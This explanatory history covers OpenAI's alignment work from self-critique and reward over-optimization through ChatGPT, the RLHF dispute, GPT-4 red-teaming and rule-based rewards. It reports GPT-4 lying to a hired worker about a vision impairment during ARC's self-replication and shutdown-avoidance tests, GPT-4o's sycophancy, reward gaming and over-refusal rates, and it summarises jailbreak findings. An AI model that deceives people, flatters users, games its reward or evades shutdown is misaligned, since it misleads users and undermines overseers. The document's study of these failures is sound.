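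A model can also help a judge by pointing out flaws in an answer. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained models to do this for summaries of one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. In one example, a model's summary placed a story about a quiet king in a medieval kingdom, and the critique corrected the setting to the video game Minecraft. By imitating human examples, the models learned to write summaries, judge whether a summary had flaws, criticize it and rewrite it.

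In the main experiment, labellers listed as many flaws as they could find in a summary. Some worked alone, and others saw up to eight critiques from the model, which they could use, edit or ignore. Labellers who saw critiques found about 50% more flaws in roughly the same time. They found at least one flaw in 78% of the model's summaries, compared with 54% for those working alone, and gave an average rating of 4.9 out of 7 rather than 5.6. Most of the additional flaws were minor, but some were serious.

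People who see a list of complaints may agree with them whether or not they are valid, so the researchers also ran a test with flaws they knew were real. They asked some labellers to write misleading summaries, each with a deliberate flaw that would be hard to notice. Other labellers found these flaws 45% of the time with the model's critiques and 27% of the time without, each with a margin of error of 5 points. The labellers who wrote the misleading summaries judged 71% of the assisted critiques valid, slightly fewer than the 73% of unassisted ones.

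The researchers also asked whether a model can detect flaws that it does not mention in its critiques. They had the model write two summaries and chose between them in two ways. One was to choose the summary that the model rated less likely to be flawed. The other was to have the model criticize both summaries, have a person judge how serious each valid criticism was, and choose the summary with the less serious problem. If the first method picks better summaries, the model's ratings contain information that its critiques leave out.

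Choosing summaries by the model's ratings gave better results than choosing them by its critiques, and the gap did not shrink as the models grew. Among the artificial tasks, the gap also appeared in a logic puzzle, but it was reversed for addition and for multiple-choice reading questions. Part of the gap may have a harmless explanation, since a model might recognize a careless labeller's style and rate the summary lower without noticing any particular flaw.

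The experiment was a proof of concept on an easy task. People needed at most about ten minutes to check a summary, so the experiment could not show how much critiques would help with work that people cannot check at all. The researchers did not go on to train a summarizer on the improved judgments. OpenAI returned to critiques in 2024 with CriticGPT, a model that finds mistakes in computer code.

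### When a higher score means a worse answer

Even with better human judgments, a language model can over-optimize its reward model, as Stiennon and colleagues found in 2020. Researchers often describe this danger with Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Over-optimization was expensive to study because each measurement required many human judgments.

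In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human judges with InstructGPT's reward model and treated its scores as the truth. This "gold" model compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of those comparisons. They then optimized a language model for a smaller reward model's score and tracked the gold model's scores for its answers.

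They measured how far the language model had moved from its starting point by averaging the log ratio from InstructGPT's drift penalty over its answers. This average is called the KL divergence. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score R followed these formulas:

best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

R is the improvement over the starting model. Roughly, α describes how much true quality improves as the model moves away from its starting point, and β describes how strongly over-optimization reduces that improvement. The researchers fitted both numbers separately for each method. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n sampling and at d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning, then falls.

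For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence equals log n − (n−1)/n, so it depends only on the number of answers, n. In an example with invented values, α is 1, β is 0.25, and the small reward model's score rises by 1.1 for each unit of d. The small models' actual scores also rose roughly in a straight line.

| Answers to choose from (n) | Distance (d) | Small reward model's score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
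| 6 | 1 | 1.1 | 0.75 |
| 150 | 2 | 2.2 | 1.00 |
| 22,000 | 3 | 3.3 | 0.75 |

Increasing the number of answers from 150 to 22,000 raises the small model's score by half and lowers true quality by a quarter. A developer who saw only the third column would think the system was still improving.

Gao and colleagues also gave a real example, in which they asked a model what is full of holes but still holds water. Among 10 answers, a small reward model scored "A sponge" highest, at 0.23, and the gold model gave it 0.48. Among 100 answers, the small model scored a description of a tornado full of sharp debris highest, at 0.90, but the gold model gave it −0.34. Among 30,000, the small model's top answer was a definition of a pothole, which the gold model scored at 0.55, slightly above the sponge. The gold model was therefore also an imperfect judge of riddles, and the smooth curves appear only when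 scores are averaged over many questions.

The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so they tolerated more optimization. Reward models of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. A larger language model gained less from optimization than a smaller one, but its gold score peaked at nearly the same distance.

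In these experiments, the drift penalty, which InstructGPT also used, had the same effect as stopping training early. It did not increase true quality at a given distance, though the researchers thought this might depend on their settings. Replacing the reward model during training looked more promising. If developers cover the same total distance d in k rounds and train a new reward model on fresh labels each time, the formula predicts an extra βd log k of true quality. The researchers derived this under simplifying assumptions and did not test it.

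"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" (2022) attributed over-optimization to two main causes. First, a reward model's errors are partly random, so choosing the answer with the highest score also selects for errors that raise the score. This reduces the gain in quality but cannot make quality fall. Second, some answers are unlike any in the reward model's training data, which is probably why quality falls. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length even when it no longer helps.

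The experiment leaves out human labellers' mistakes, since the gold model's labels were correct by definition. The book, browsing and critique projects were attempts to reduce those mistakes. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*, from April 2022, estimates that with real human preferences, on tasks such as summarization, reinforcement learning could usually reach a KL divergence of about 10 before true quality began to fall.

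Other researchers have built on these formulas more directly than on anything else in this group of papers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits newer methods that train on comparisons without a separate reward model. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) shows mathematically that the drift penalty can fail if a reward model occasionally makes extremely large errors. A language model can then earn an arbitrarily high reward while staying close to its starting point and being no more useful than before. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) examines how over-optimization depends on the amount of comparison data, a question that Gao and colleagues left open.

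### The plan of August 2022

On 24 August 2022, Leike, Schulman and Jeff Wu explained how this research fitted into OpenAI's alignment plan. The plan had three parts: train AI systems with human feedback, train AI systems to help people give that feedback, and train AI systems to do alignment research.

They did not expect RLHF to be enough for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most kinds of work, so they included a second part based mainly on recursive reward modelling. They presented the book, WebGPT and critique projects as its first examples. They also thought that nobody knew an alignment method that would work for AI of any level of ability, and that finding one was probably very hard. In the third part, OpenAI would therefore try to build a system good enough at alignment research to make faster progress than people could. People would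 then spend more and more of their time reviewing its work.

The three authors thought such a system would be easier to align than a general one, because it needed human-level ability only in a few areas. Language models already contained a lot of information about human values, did not pursue goals of their own by default, and could do much of the work without unrestricted internet access.

They also wrote that OpenAI was investing too little in interpretability and in robustness, the study of how models behave in unusual or hostile conditions. They warned that AI assistants could amplify their own subtle flaws through the judgments they helped people make, and that even the least capable model that could help with alignment research might be too dangerous to use.

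### Objections to the plan

Much of the criticism concerned the claim that evaluating alignment research is far easier than producing it. *Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, welcomes AI research assistants but objects to relying on them as the main source of progress, because alignment research is currently hard to evaluate. Leike answered this kind of objection in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* (December 2022). He pointed to the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, where a paper takes perhaps 1,000 hours to write and 12 hours to review, yet separate committees agree on whether to accept it 77% of the time.

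Agreement among reviewers is weak evidence here because they can share a blind spot. Leike acknowledged that work designed to deceive could be much harder to check. A malicious system could plant a hidden weakness in a model just by controlling the random numbers used in training, and a reviewer who did not know about this method would miss it.

A model may also know things it cannot explain. Leike discussed a hypothetical AI that designs a drug by predicting its effects on the body but cannot explain why it should be safe. Even a person with an equally capable assistant could not check the drug without human trials. He proposed rejecting work that the system cannot justify, even if some of it is correct. Losing that correct work is a form of alignment tax, but he thought an automated researcher could bear a high tax because it would not have to compete for customers. He also found the gap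 between models' ability to detect flaws and their ability to describe them surprisingly small, and his team had since struggled to find a clear example of it elsewhere. But it worried him that the gap did not shrink in larger models.

Other critics feared that the plan would speed up capabilities research, since a system that could automate alignment experiments could also make AI more capable. Leike replied that other people would automate machine-learning research anyway. Once they had, a company could move computing power to alignment whenever alignment methods fell behind, which is easier than finding more researchers or asking colleagues to stop their work. This only helps if the company's leaders choose to move the computing power.

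The plan concentrated on giving a model the right feedback. Inner alignment is the problem that a model may learn a different goal from the one the feedback rewards, and behave well until it meets a new situation. When a reader asked about this under *OpenAI's alignment plans*, a discussion of the plan on LessWrong, an OpenAI employee pointed to Leike's ideas but doubted they would work in the worst case. Leike proposed to keep supervising models after release, detect when they meet unfamiliar situations and retrain them on those situations. This requires a reward model that is still reliable in those situations, and Gao and colleagues had just measured how a reward model's score can stop matching the quality of a language model's answers as those answers change.

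Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long been pessimistic about alignment, argued that good alignment research requires the ability to plan creatively towards goals, and that this ability would make an AI dangerous. Leike thought that much weaker systems could help with the research. He gave the example of a program that proves mathematical theorems, since a simple proof checker can verify its output.

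The Superalignment team adopted a more ambitious version of the plan in 2023. In January 2026, Leike, who now works at Anthropic, described progress on the plan's ideas in *Alignment is not solved*. Anthropic's model Claude was writing almost all of the research code there and could run standard experiments mostly by itself. But his colleagues had made little progress on scalable oversight, despite spending much of 2025 on hard tasks without clear right answers, and they did not know why. He still thought a human-level automated researcher was in sight, because researchers can measure progress in many areas of alignment without solving scalable oversight first. A commenter objected that closely related models tend to make the same mistakes, so they cannot correct one another as independent research groups do.

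## ChatGPT and the dispute over human-feedback training

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free research preview, and its employees did not expect much. Some of them bet on how many people would use it in the first week. The highest guess was 100,000, according to an account quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2023) on his blog. Many employees who had not worked on ChatGPT, including some in safety roles, did not notice the launch. OpenAI's president said it had a million users within five days, and analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January.

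ChatGPT is the product that OpenAI's alignment research most clearly shaped, so people who argue about the value of that research usually end up arguing about ChatGPT.

### How OpenAI built ChatGPT

In its announcement of ChatGPT, OpenAI (2022) said it had used "the same methods as InstructGPT" but collected the data slightly differently. It started from a model in the GPT-3.5 series that had finished training in early 2022. Trainers wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and could use a model's suggestions for their replies. OpenAI mixed these conversations with InstructGPT's data, which it converted into dialogue.

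To get comparisons for the reward model, OpenAI took conversations between trainers and the chatbot, picked one of the chatbot's messages at random and generated several alternatives, which trainers ranked. OpenAI then fine-tuned the chatbot with PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm used in the InstructGPT paper, and repeated the process several times. Unlike ChatGPT, the default API models of January 2022 were trained without reinforcement learning.

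ChatGPT also descended from WebGPT, the question-answering model with a web browser. John Schulman, who led the work on both, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2024 that people who ask questions always want to ask follow-up questions, so the next version had to be conversational. The team kept the browser at first, then gave it less emphasis because GPT-3.5 already knew so much. After GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, OpenAI's staff were so impressed by its instruction-following versions that they forgot about chat for a while. Schulman's team carried on and eventually combined the chat data with the instruction data. A researcher from that period described the result as "WebGPT minus the Web", according to *What just happened?*, a recent critical history of alignment research whose author joined OpenAI in 2021.

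The chat format made labelling easier. Schulman thought that the task of completing a text "in a nice or helpful way" confused both the model and the labeller, whereas people already had an idea of how a helpful robot should behave. He also found that the chat models were better at recognising what they did not know.

ChatGPT's credits include at least ten of the InstructGPT paper's 20 authors, including Jan Leike, Ryan Lowe and Long Ouyang. Paul Christiano, who had left OpenAI almost two years earlier, is not listed.

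### The charge and the defence

Critics of RLHF argue that it turned pretrained models, which were impressive but awkward to use, into products useful enough to sell. In their view, the success of these products brought in money and drew rivals into the market, so AI advanced faster and left less time for safety research. They also argue that the models learned to produce whatever their judges liked, which is not the same as being honest or safe. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argued the economic part of this case against Christiano in early 2023, and *What just happened?* extends it to Anthropic and DeepMind.

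Christiano had published his defence, *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, in January 2023. He argued that developers would have adopted RLHF anyway once it became commercially important, and that his work had sped up AI only slightly. He also thought researchers could not make much progress on harder alignment problems until they had put the basic solution into practice. Debate and recursive reward modelling, for example, also train a model on judgments that are expensive to collect. He thought it unwise to slow AI down by leaving it bad at doing what people want, and compared this to opposing improvements to the tax code so that taxes stay painful and unpopular.

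### What made ChatGPT popular

Habryka attributed most of ChatGPT's success to RLHF, because he saw it as the only substantial difference from GPT-3. That overstates RLHF's role, since GPT-3.5 was itself a considerably better model. Christiano gave more weight to the product, which was built for conversation and easy for anyone to use, and to the fact that most people had not noticed how much language models had improved since 2020. A GPT-3.5 model that followed instructions had been on OpenAI's API for months without attracting comparable attention.

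The best available comparison is between two GPT-3.5 models. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 by imitation and text-davinci-003 with reinforcement learning. It released text-davinci-003 two days before ChatGPT, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 series as GPT-4 rumors fly*. Christiano had seen head-to-head tests that suggested "real but modest" improvements. But other participants in the discussion under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* pointed out that the two models might also differ in their data, so even this comparison does not isolate the effect of RLHF.

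*What just happened?* cites a more dramatic result, in which the smallest InstructGPT model beat the full-size GPT-3. The essay says the larger model had been through supervised fine-tuning, which would make the result strong evidence that reinforcement learning works better than imitation. This appears to be a mistake, because the larger model in OpenAI's announcement is plain GPT-3. The result therefore shows the combined benefit of demonstrations and reinforcement learning.

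Christiano thought that imitating good dialogues would have had a very similar effect to RLHF. Schulman's account partly supports this view. He told Patel that an outside developer with access to GPT-3.5 could have come "pretty close" to ChatGPT without reinforcement learning. But one round of training on human-written answers would not have been enough, because a model cannot perfectly imitate text that it might not have been able to write itself. People would have had to correct the model's own outputs over several rounds, which Schulman said "looks a bit more like RL". This method would still have used human feedback, but not a reward model.

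Habryka also cited as evidence Sydney, the chatbot that Microsoft added to Bing in February 2023, which sometimes became hostile to users. The writer Gwern Branwen guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. If so, Habryka argued, Sydney showed how much worse a commercial chatbot was without the method. Another participant thought that Microsoft had simply trained Sydney badly, because it repeated itself in a way that text-davinci-002 and Google's chatbot LaMDA did not, even though neither of them had used RLHF. Sydney also searched the web, and some users planted pages for it to find.

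Sydney is therefore weak evidence about RLHF, but it exposes a gap in Christiano's argument. Tests on ordinary prompts measure how good a typical answer is. A company deciding whether to release a chatbot may care more about its worst answers, especially when thousands of people are trying to provoke them. Even if RLHF improved typical answers only modestly, it could still determine whether a company was willing to release the product. When OpenAI announced ChatGPT, it credited RLHF with substantial reductions in harmful and untruthful outputs, though it gave no figures.

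### How much faster AI advanced

Habryka estimated that ChatGPT had the same effect as an extra $10 billion of investment in AI. He guessed that total investment in 2023, including spending inside large technology companies, was between $200 billion and $500 billion, and that about a quarter of this, or $50 billion to $125 billion, depended on how well particular products did. ChatGPT would have to account for 8% to 20% of that quarter to have a $10 billion effect.

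Christiano had called the figure unreasonable, but he was thinking of a narrower kind of investment. Once Habryka explained his definition, Christiano was willing to accept an increase of 2% to 5%. The remaining disagreement was about time:

| | Christiano | Habryka |
|---|---|---|
| How much sooner AGI arrives because of ChatGPT | 1 to 4 weeks | 8 to 16 weeks |
| Main reason | Other events would soon have shown the public what language models could do | ChatGPT's success directed money towards AGI and set off a race |

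These are guesses about ChatGPT as a whole. Habryka attributed at least half of its impact to RLHF, which would be at least four to eight weeks by his figures. Christiano would have attributed much less to it. He guessed that his own work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, on RLHF and early language models, had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent in that period, and three-tenths of a percent of four years would be about four days.

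Habryka was at least as worried about which companies would join the race. Fortune's *The inside story of ChatGPT* reported that Microsoft had backed OpenAI with billions of dollars. Google now had a reason to respond. Habryka expected both to be less careful than the existing AGI companies, and thought AI would be much harder to regulate once two firms that large had committed to it. Another participant thought regulation might instead become easier, because large companies often welcome rules that hurt smaller competitors more, and because sudden advances can alarm the public into supporting regulation.

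In the boom that followed, according to *What just happened?*, AI investment accounted for 39% of growth in US real GDP in the first nine months of 2025, and five technology companies now spend more on capital projects than the whole world invests in oil and gas production. The size of the boom does not show how much of it ChatGPT caused. If growth in AI feeds on itself, an early push matters more than Christiano's estimate suggests. But a technology that can attract this much money would probably have attracted a lot of it without ChatGPT. Christiano expected GPT-4 to alert people to AI's potential if nothing else had, and it was released less than four months after ChatGPT.

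The weakest part of Christiano's defence is his argument that some of the lost time would have been lost anyway. If developers had avoided RLHF, he argued, people would have kept underestimating AI, and progress would have been more abrupt when they found out. Researchers call this kind of unused potential an overhang. The argument works only if something else, such as the supply of computer chips, limits how fast AI can advance later. *What just happened?* objects that people concerned about safety have used similar reasoning to justify speeding up one input after another, until nothing remains to act as the limit. Investment in chips has since grown along with everything else. The essay adds that many of the same people, including Christiano, now take seriously the possibility that AI could rapidly improve itself through better software alone. In that case, using up spare hardware early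 would not have slowed later progress.

The two men agreed that the earlier work of scaling up language models also mattered. Habryka guessed that the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 had increased investment more than the step from GPT-3.5 to ChatGPT. Christiano thought the best argument against safety-minded staff at OpenAI was that they had helped to train large language models in the first place. Dario Amodei led the effort to scale up GPT-3, partly on the grounds that alignment research needed stronger models. An assessment of RLHF alone therefore leaves out what may be the larger effect.

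### Parallel work at Anthropic, DeepMind and Google

Someone else might have developed RLHF for language models if OpenAI's safety researchers had not. Four projects from other laboratories help indicate how soon that might have happened.

| Date | System | Training | Link to OpenAI's early work on RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2021 | Google's FLAN | Imitation of correct answers from public datasets, with added instructions | No shared authors |
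| December 2021 | Anthropic's first assistant paper | Prompting, imitation and reward models, but no reinforcement learning | Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI |
| April 2022 | Anthropic's second assistant paper | RLHF on conversations | Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI |
| September 2022 | DeepMind's Sparrow | RLHF on conversations, with written rules and web search | Geoffrey Irving worked on both |

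Anthropic's RLHF assistant came seven months before ChatGPT, and DeepMind's Sparrow came two months before it. At ChatGPT's launch, The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now* mentioned Sparrow as a recent chatbot with similar training. Either Anthropic or DeepMind could have supplied the human-feedback method if OpenAI had dropped it in 2021.

It is much harder to say what would have happened if the original researchers had never worked on RLHF. Habryka refused to count Anthropic as independent evidence because of its origins, and the same objection applies to DeepMind's Sparrow. DeepMind had collaborated on the 2017 experiments, and Irving moved there after starting OpenAI's first team for fine-tuning language models with human feedback, which produced the 2019 paper.

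FLAN is the only independent project in the table, and its developers did not use human comparisons. It supports the narrower claim that companies would soon have trained models to follow instructions even if no one had developed RLHF. InstructGPT clearly outperformed a FLAN-trained GPT-3, which suggests that early products built without RLHF would have been worse at the open-ended tasks customers wanted. Developers would then have had a commercial reason to look for a better method, but it is unclear how long they would have taken to arrive at RLHF.

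Christiano thought that Schulman would have got there anyway. Habryka replied that Schulman cared about safety too, and might have avoided RLHF if someone had convinced him that it would speed up commercialisation. Christiano doubted this because he thought Schulman wanted to make useful things. *What just happened?* criticises these overlapping groups, arguing that the people most likely to build such a chatbot first were nearly all alignment researchers, and that each could excuse the work by saying that one of the others would do it.

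A company could develop human-feedback training without launching a product. Google had already built chatbots, including Meena and LaMDA, which Schulman remembered as good at playing characters but less useful for practical work such as improving code. DeepMind published its research on Sparrow without releasing the chatbot to the public. OpenAI's decision to offer ChatGPT free to everyone was a separate cause of what followed, and the alignment researchers' responsibility for that decision depends on how much say they had in it.

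### What alignment research gained

One reader told Christiano that his defence undermined itself, because if RLHF would have arrived anyway, developing it had achieved nothing, good or bad. Christiano answered that "doing things sooner and in a different way matters", and that most research has this kind of effect. This is a fair reply, but it applies to the harms as well, since an early start on RLHF let companies sell products based on it sooner, just as it let alignment researchers build on it sooner.

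OpenAI's researchers built on RLHF in the book-summary, WebGPT and over-optimization projects. Christiano also thought RLHF made other failures easier to study, because researchers can deliberately train a model with a weak judge and see whether it learns to mislead the judge.

The more ambitious follow-up methods, such as debate and task-splitting, mostly did not work well on GPT-3. Christiano had expected them to start giving interesting results with a model the size of Curie, one of the smaller versions of GPT-3, but he estimated that he was wrong by about two orders of magnitude. He said the most compelling argument against the impact of his work was that, given these results, researchers could have waited for others to develop RLHF and spent the time on approaches that suited smaller models.

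*What just happened?* goes further and argues that the series of papers leading to InstructGPT contains very little that a far-sighted capabilities researcher would have done differently. Its author does not claim to know that speeding up AI has been bad for the world. The essay's main complaint is that people at AI companies can nearly always imagine some alternative history in which their work helped, and have strong incentives to believe it.

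### Flattery

The last part of the charge is that RLHF teaches models to please their judges. Leike agreed that this was a risk. He told 80,000 Hours in 2023 that RLHF trains a system to avoid the mistakes that people would find, whereas developers want one that avoids every mistake it can recognize. A judge who misses the remaining mistakes cannot tell the two kinds of system apart.

OpenAI reported mild forms of the problem when it launched ChatGPT. The chatbot was often too wordy, partly because trainers preferred long answers that looked thorough and partly because of over-optimization. It also stated falsehoods convincingly, and OpenAI explained that reinforcement learning had no "source of truth" to check answers against. Training the model to imitate human answers had a related flaw, because when a trainer confidently states a fact the model does not know, the model may learn to sound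 confident without learning the fact.

A more serious case came in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model most people were then using in ChatGPT. The update had made the model sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished rolling out the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* puts ChatGPT's weekly users at 500 million.

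OpenAI traced the sycophancy to several changes that had each looked beneficial, including new uses of memory, more recent data, and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. Users sometimes prefer a model that agrees with them, and OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI did not publish an experiment that separated the effect of the ratings from the effects of the other changes.

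The episode supports the critics, but its evidence is stronger against some kinds of human feedback than others. The trainers who ranked answers for the first ChatGPT were paid to judge them, whereas a user who clicks a thumbs-up is often judging an answer about their own plans or opinions, so user feedback can reward flattery more directly. If OpenAI's explanation is right, another reward signal had been limiting this behaviour.

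The checks before release failed in the same way as the training. The results of OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company trusted the users' reactions and launched the update. OpenAI later called this "the wrong call".

OpenAI's published guidelines for its models already discouraged sycophancy, and its staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time. Its researchers were also studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model. But OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that an update had to go through before release. After the withdrawal, it began adding one and promised to block launches over problems with a model's behaviour even when users' ratings were good.

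## GPT-4's red-teaming, system card and release decisions

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it on 14 March 2023. In the months between, it recruited outside experts for red-teaming, the practice of trying to make a model behave harmfully to find its faults before release. It then retrained the model and described the risks, tests and safeguards in a system card, a document published alongside the model.

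OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) ends with the system card, which describes in some detail how GPT-4 misbehaved. OpenAI disclosed almost nothing about how it had built the model. It left the model's size, architecture, training data and computing power out of the report, citing competition as well as safety.

### What the outside testers found

More than 50 experts took part in the red-teaming, from fields including chemistry, biological and nuclear risks, cybersecurity, disinformation, fairness, law, healthcare and alignment research. OpenAI thanked 41 of them by name and noted that taking part did not mean endorsing its release plans. It also acknowledged that the group leaned towards people with advanced degrees and ties to English-speaking Western countries, which probably affected the risks they looked for.

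The testers found the purely pretrained model too awkward to red-team usefully. They worked mostly with an early version that followed instructions but had few safeguards, and later with versions with some of the new safeguards. OpenAI's own staff red-teamed the release version on 10 March, four days before launch.

Testers put the same questions about weapons to GPT-4 and to ordinary search engines. GPT-4 shortened the research, in some cases by several hours, without making it less accurate. The information was already public but hard to find, and OpenAI thought it would be most useful to people without scientific training. But GPT-4 was often vague or wrong, especially in long answers with many steps, and testers could not get it to design new biochemical substances. They did not try to estimate how likely anyone was to use GPT-4 for weapons research.

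One tester connected GPT-4 to a search tool for scientific papers, a database of molecules and a tool that checked whether a compound was for sale. The system started with a leukaemia drug as a harmless stand-in and found similar compounds that the tester could buy. When the tester ordered one, the supplier insisted on a university or laboratory address, but the package arrived at the tester's home. Testing the model alone would not have revealed this risk, because it came from combining GPT-4 with other tools.

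GPT-4 could explain security flaws in short programs but was poor at writing attacks that exploited them. It drafted convincing phishing emails when a tester supplied background on the target. Testers thought GPT-4 could rival human propagandists in many areas, especially with a human editor. Some versions of the model hedged when asked whether women should be allowed to vote.

Paul Christiano's Alignment Research Center tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself to new computers, acquire money and avoid being shut down. It gave the model a simple program that let it run code and reason through a task, and concluded that GPT-4 was ineffective at these tasks. In one exercise, the model told a hired worker that it needed help with a CAPTCHA because it had a vision impairment.

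The center could not fine-tune the model and never had the final version, which could handle longer texts and was sometimes better at solving problems. OpenAI acknowledged that judging the released model reliably would require both fine-tuning and access to the final version. The result was reassuring about the versions the center tested, but OpenAI did not repeat the test on the final version before releasing it.

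### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI used the experts' findings to choose what to measure and what to retrain. For example, after a chemist got the early model to give instructions for making a dangerous substance, OpenAI collected more data to train it to refuse such requests. OpenAI also used the testers' prompts in training, paid labellers to try to get around the safeguards, removed some erotic text from the pretraining data and built new classifiers to detect misuse.

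OpenAI used GPT-4 to help correct its own hallucinations, in this case statements that the supplied text did not support. GPT-4 answered a prompt, listed the hallucinations in its answer, and rewrote the answer without them. If it found none in the new version, OpenAI used the original and rewritten answers as a comparison for training the reward model. Otherwise the process repeated, up to five times. The method resembles OpenAI's 2022 work on self-critique, and it can remove only the hallucinations that GPT-4 recognises.

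| Measure | Compared with | GPT-4 at release |
|---|---|---|
| Responding to requests for disallowed content | GPT-3.5 | 82% less often |
| Following OpenAI's policy on sensitive requests, such as medical advice | GPT-3.5 | 29% more often |
| Toxic continuations of sentences from the web | GPT-3.5: 6.48% | 0.73% |
| Avoiding false statements about the world | Latest GPT-3.5 | 19 points higher |
| Avoiding inventions when given a text to work from | Latest GPT-3.5 | 29 points higher |
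| Accuracy on TruthfulQA, the test of misconceptions | An earlier version: about 30% | About 60% |

Most of these comparisons are with GPT-3.5, a weaker model with different training, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from the safety work. TruthfulQA offers better evidence. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4 was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on this test, and most of its advantage appeared after RLHF.

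Fine-tuning also damaged the model's calibration, which is how well its confidence matches its accuracy. If a well-calibrated model gives each of 100 answers an 80% chance of being right, about 80 of them are. On a set of multiple-choice questions, the average gap between GPT-4's confidence and its accuracy grew from 0.7 percentage points after pretraining to 7.4 after fine-tuning. Its exam scores barely changed, so an ordinary test of ability would not detect this alignment tax.

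GPT-4's safeguards had obvious gaps. When asked for a way to express hatred of Jews that Twitter would not remove, the early model suggested euphemisms, and the release version wrote a sentence expressing strong dislike of people who follow Judaism. OpenAI published this example, along with instructions that could still get the model to break its rules, and described the safeguards as limited and brittle.

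### Rewards based on written rules

After training on human feedback, an early version of GPT-4 sometimes helped with crimes, but it also refused to tell a user where to buy cheap cigarettes. OpenAI blamed gaps in the labellers' instructions. It needed a way to correct particular behaviours without collecting new human comparisons each time.

OpenAI used a rule-based reward model to train GPT-4 to refuse harmful requests and answer innocent ones. A copy of GPT-4 received an answer to grade, usually with the user's prompt, and a set of written rules in multiple-choice form. It decided, for example, whether the answer was a refusal in the desired style, an evasive refusal, harmful content or a safe reply. OpenAI turned this grade into an extra reward during reinforcement learning. To teach the model to tell these requests apart, OpenAI had its models rewrite harmful prompts into harmless ones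 that looked as similar as possible.

DeepMind's Sparrow had already used written rules, but it learned to apply them from more than 14,000 conversations that people had annotated. OpenAI's grader needed far fewer human labels. The company explained the method in detail in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024), which tested a more developed version.

They broke OpenAI's policies into simple statements that are true or false of an answer, such as "contains a short apology" or "is judgmental". A language model estimates the probability that each statement is true, and the total reward is:

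R_total(p, c) = R_rm(p, c) + Σ wᵢφᵢ(p, c)

Here p is the prompt, c is the answer, and R_rm is the score from a reward model trained only on helpfulness. Each φᵢ is a number from the grader, usually the probability that one statement is true, and wᵢ is that statement's weight. The weights depend on whether the right response is a plain refusal, a sympathetic refusal (for example, to someone who mentions self-harm) or an ordinary answer.

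To find the weights, the researchers generated good and bad answers to each prompt, ranked them by the written rules and minimised this loss over pairs:

loss = max(0, 1 + R_total(worse answer) − R_total(better answer))

The loss is zero once the better answer scores at least one point higher than the worse one. In an example with invented numbers, a user asks for instructions for a violent crime. An apologetic refusal adds 1 point, judgmental language subtracts 1.5 and compliance subtracts 2.

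| Answer | Helpfulness score | Score from the rules | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, polite refusal | 1.5 | +1.0 | 2.5 |
| Refusal that lectures the user | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1.0 |
| The instructions | 2.0 | −2.0 | 0.0 |

If the model were rewarded only for helpfulness, it would learn to give the instructions. With the rules added, the polite refusal scores highest, by 1.5 points. Each type of response has only about 20 weights, so fitting them takes a few minutes on a laptop. If the policy changes, the developers can edit the rules instead of paying people to relabel everything.

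The researchers labelled 518 answers by hand to improve the grader's instructions. They compared the model trained with their method to one trained only for helpfulness and one trained on safety ratings from experienced annotators. Members of the research team then judged answers from all three without knowing which model had written each one.

| Training | Answers without unsafe content | Safe requests not refused | F1 |
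|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Human safety ratings | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

F1 is the harmonic mean of the first two columns, so it is high only if both are high. The model trained with rule-based rewards had the best F1, but the model trained on human ratings was safer. On a separate set of unsafe prompts from real users, about 4% of the rule-trained model's answers contained disallowed content, compared with 0.2% for the model trained on human ratings. F1 gives equal weight to unnecessary refusals and unsafe answers. That may be reasonable for erotic fiction, but a developer worried about weapons would probably accept many more refusals to prevent one harmful answer.

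The first model trained on the human ratings refused every safe request in the test because the comparisons included too few examples of bad refusals, and the researchers had to adjust the data to fix this. Annotators can also introduce unwanted habits. In one experiment, some favoured answers about self-harm that gave a US telephone number, which would not help people elsewhere.

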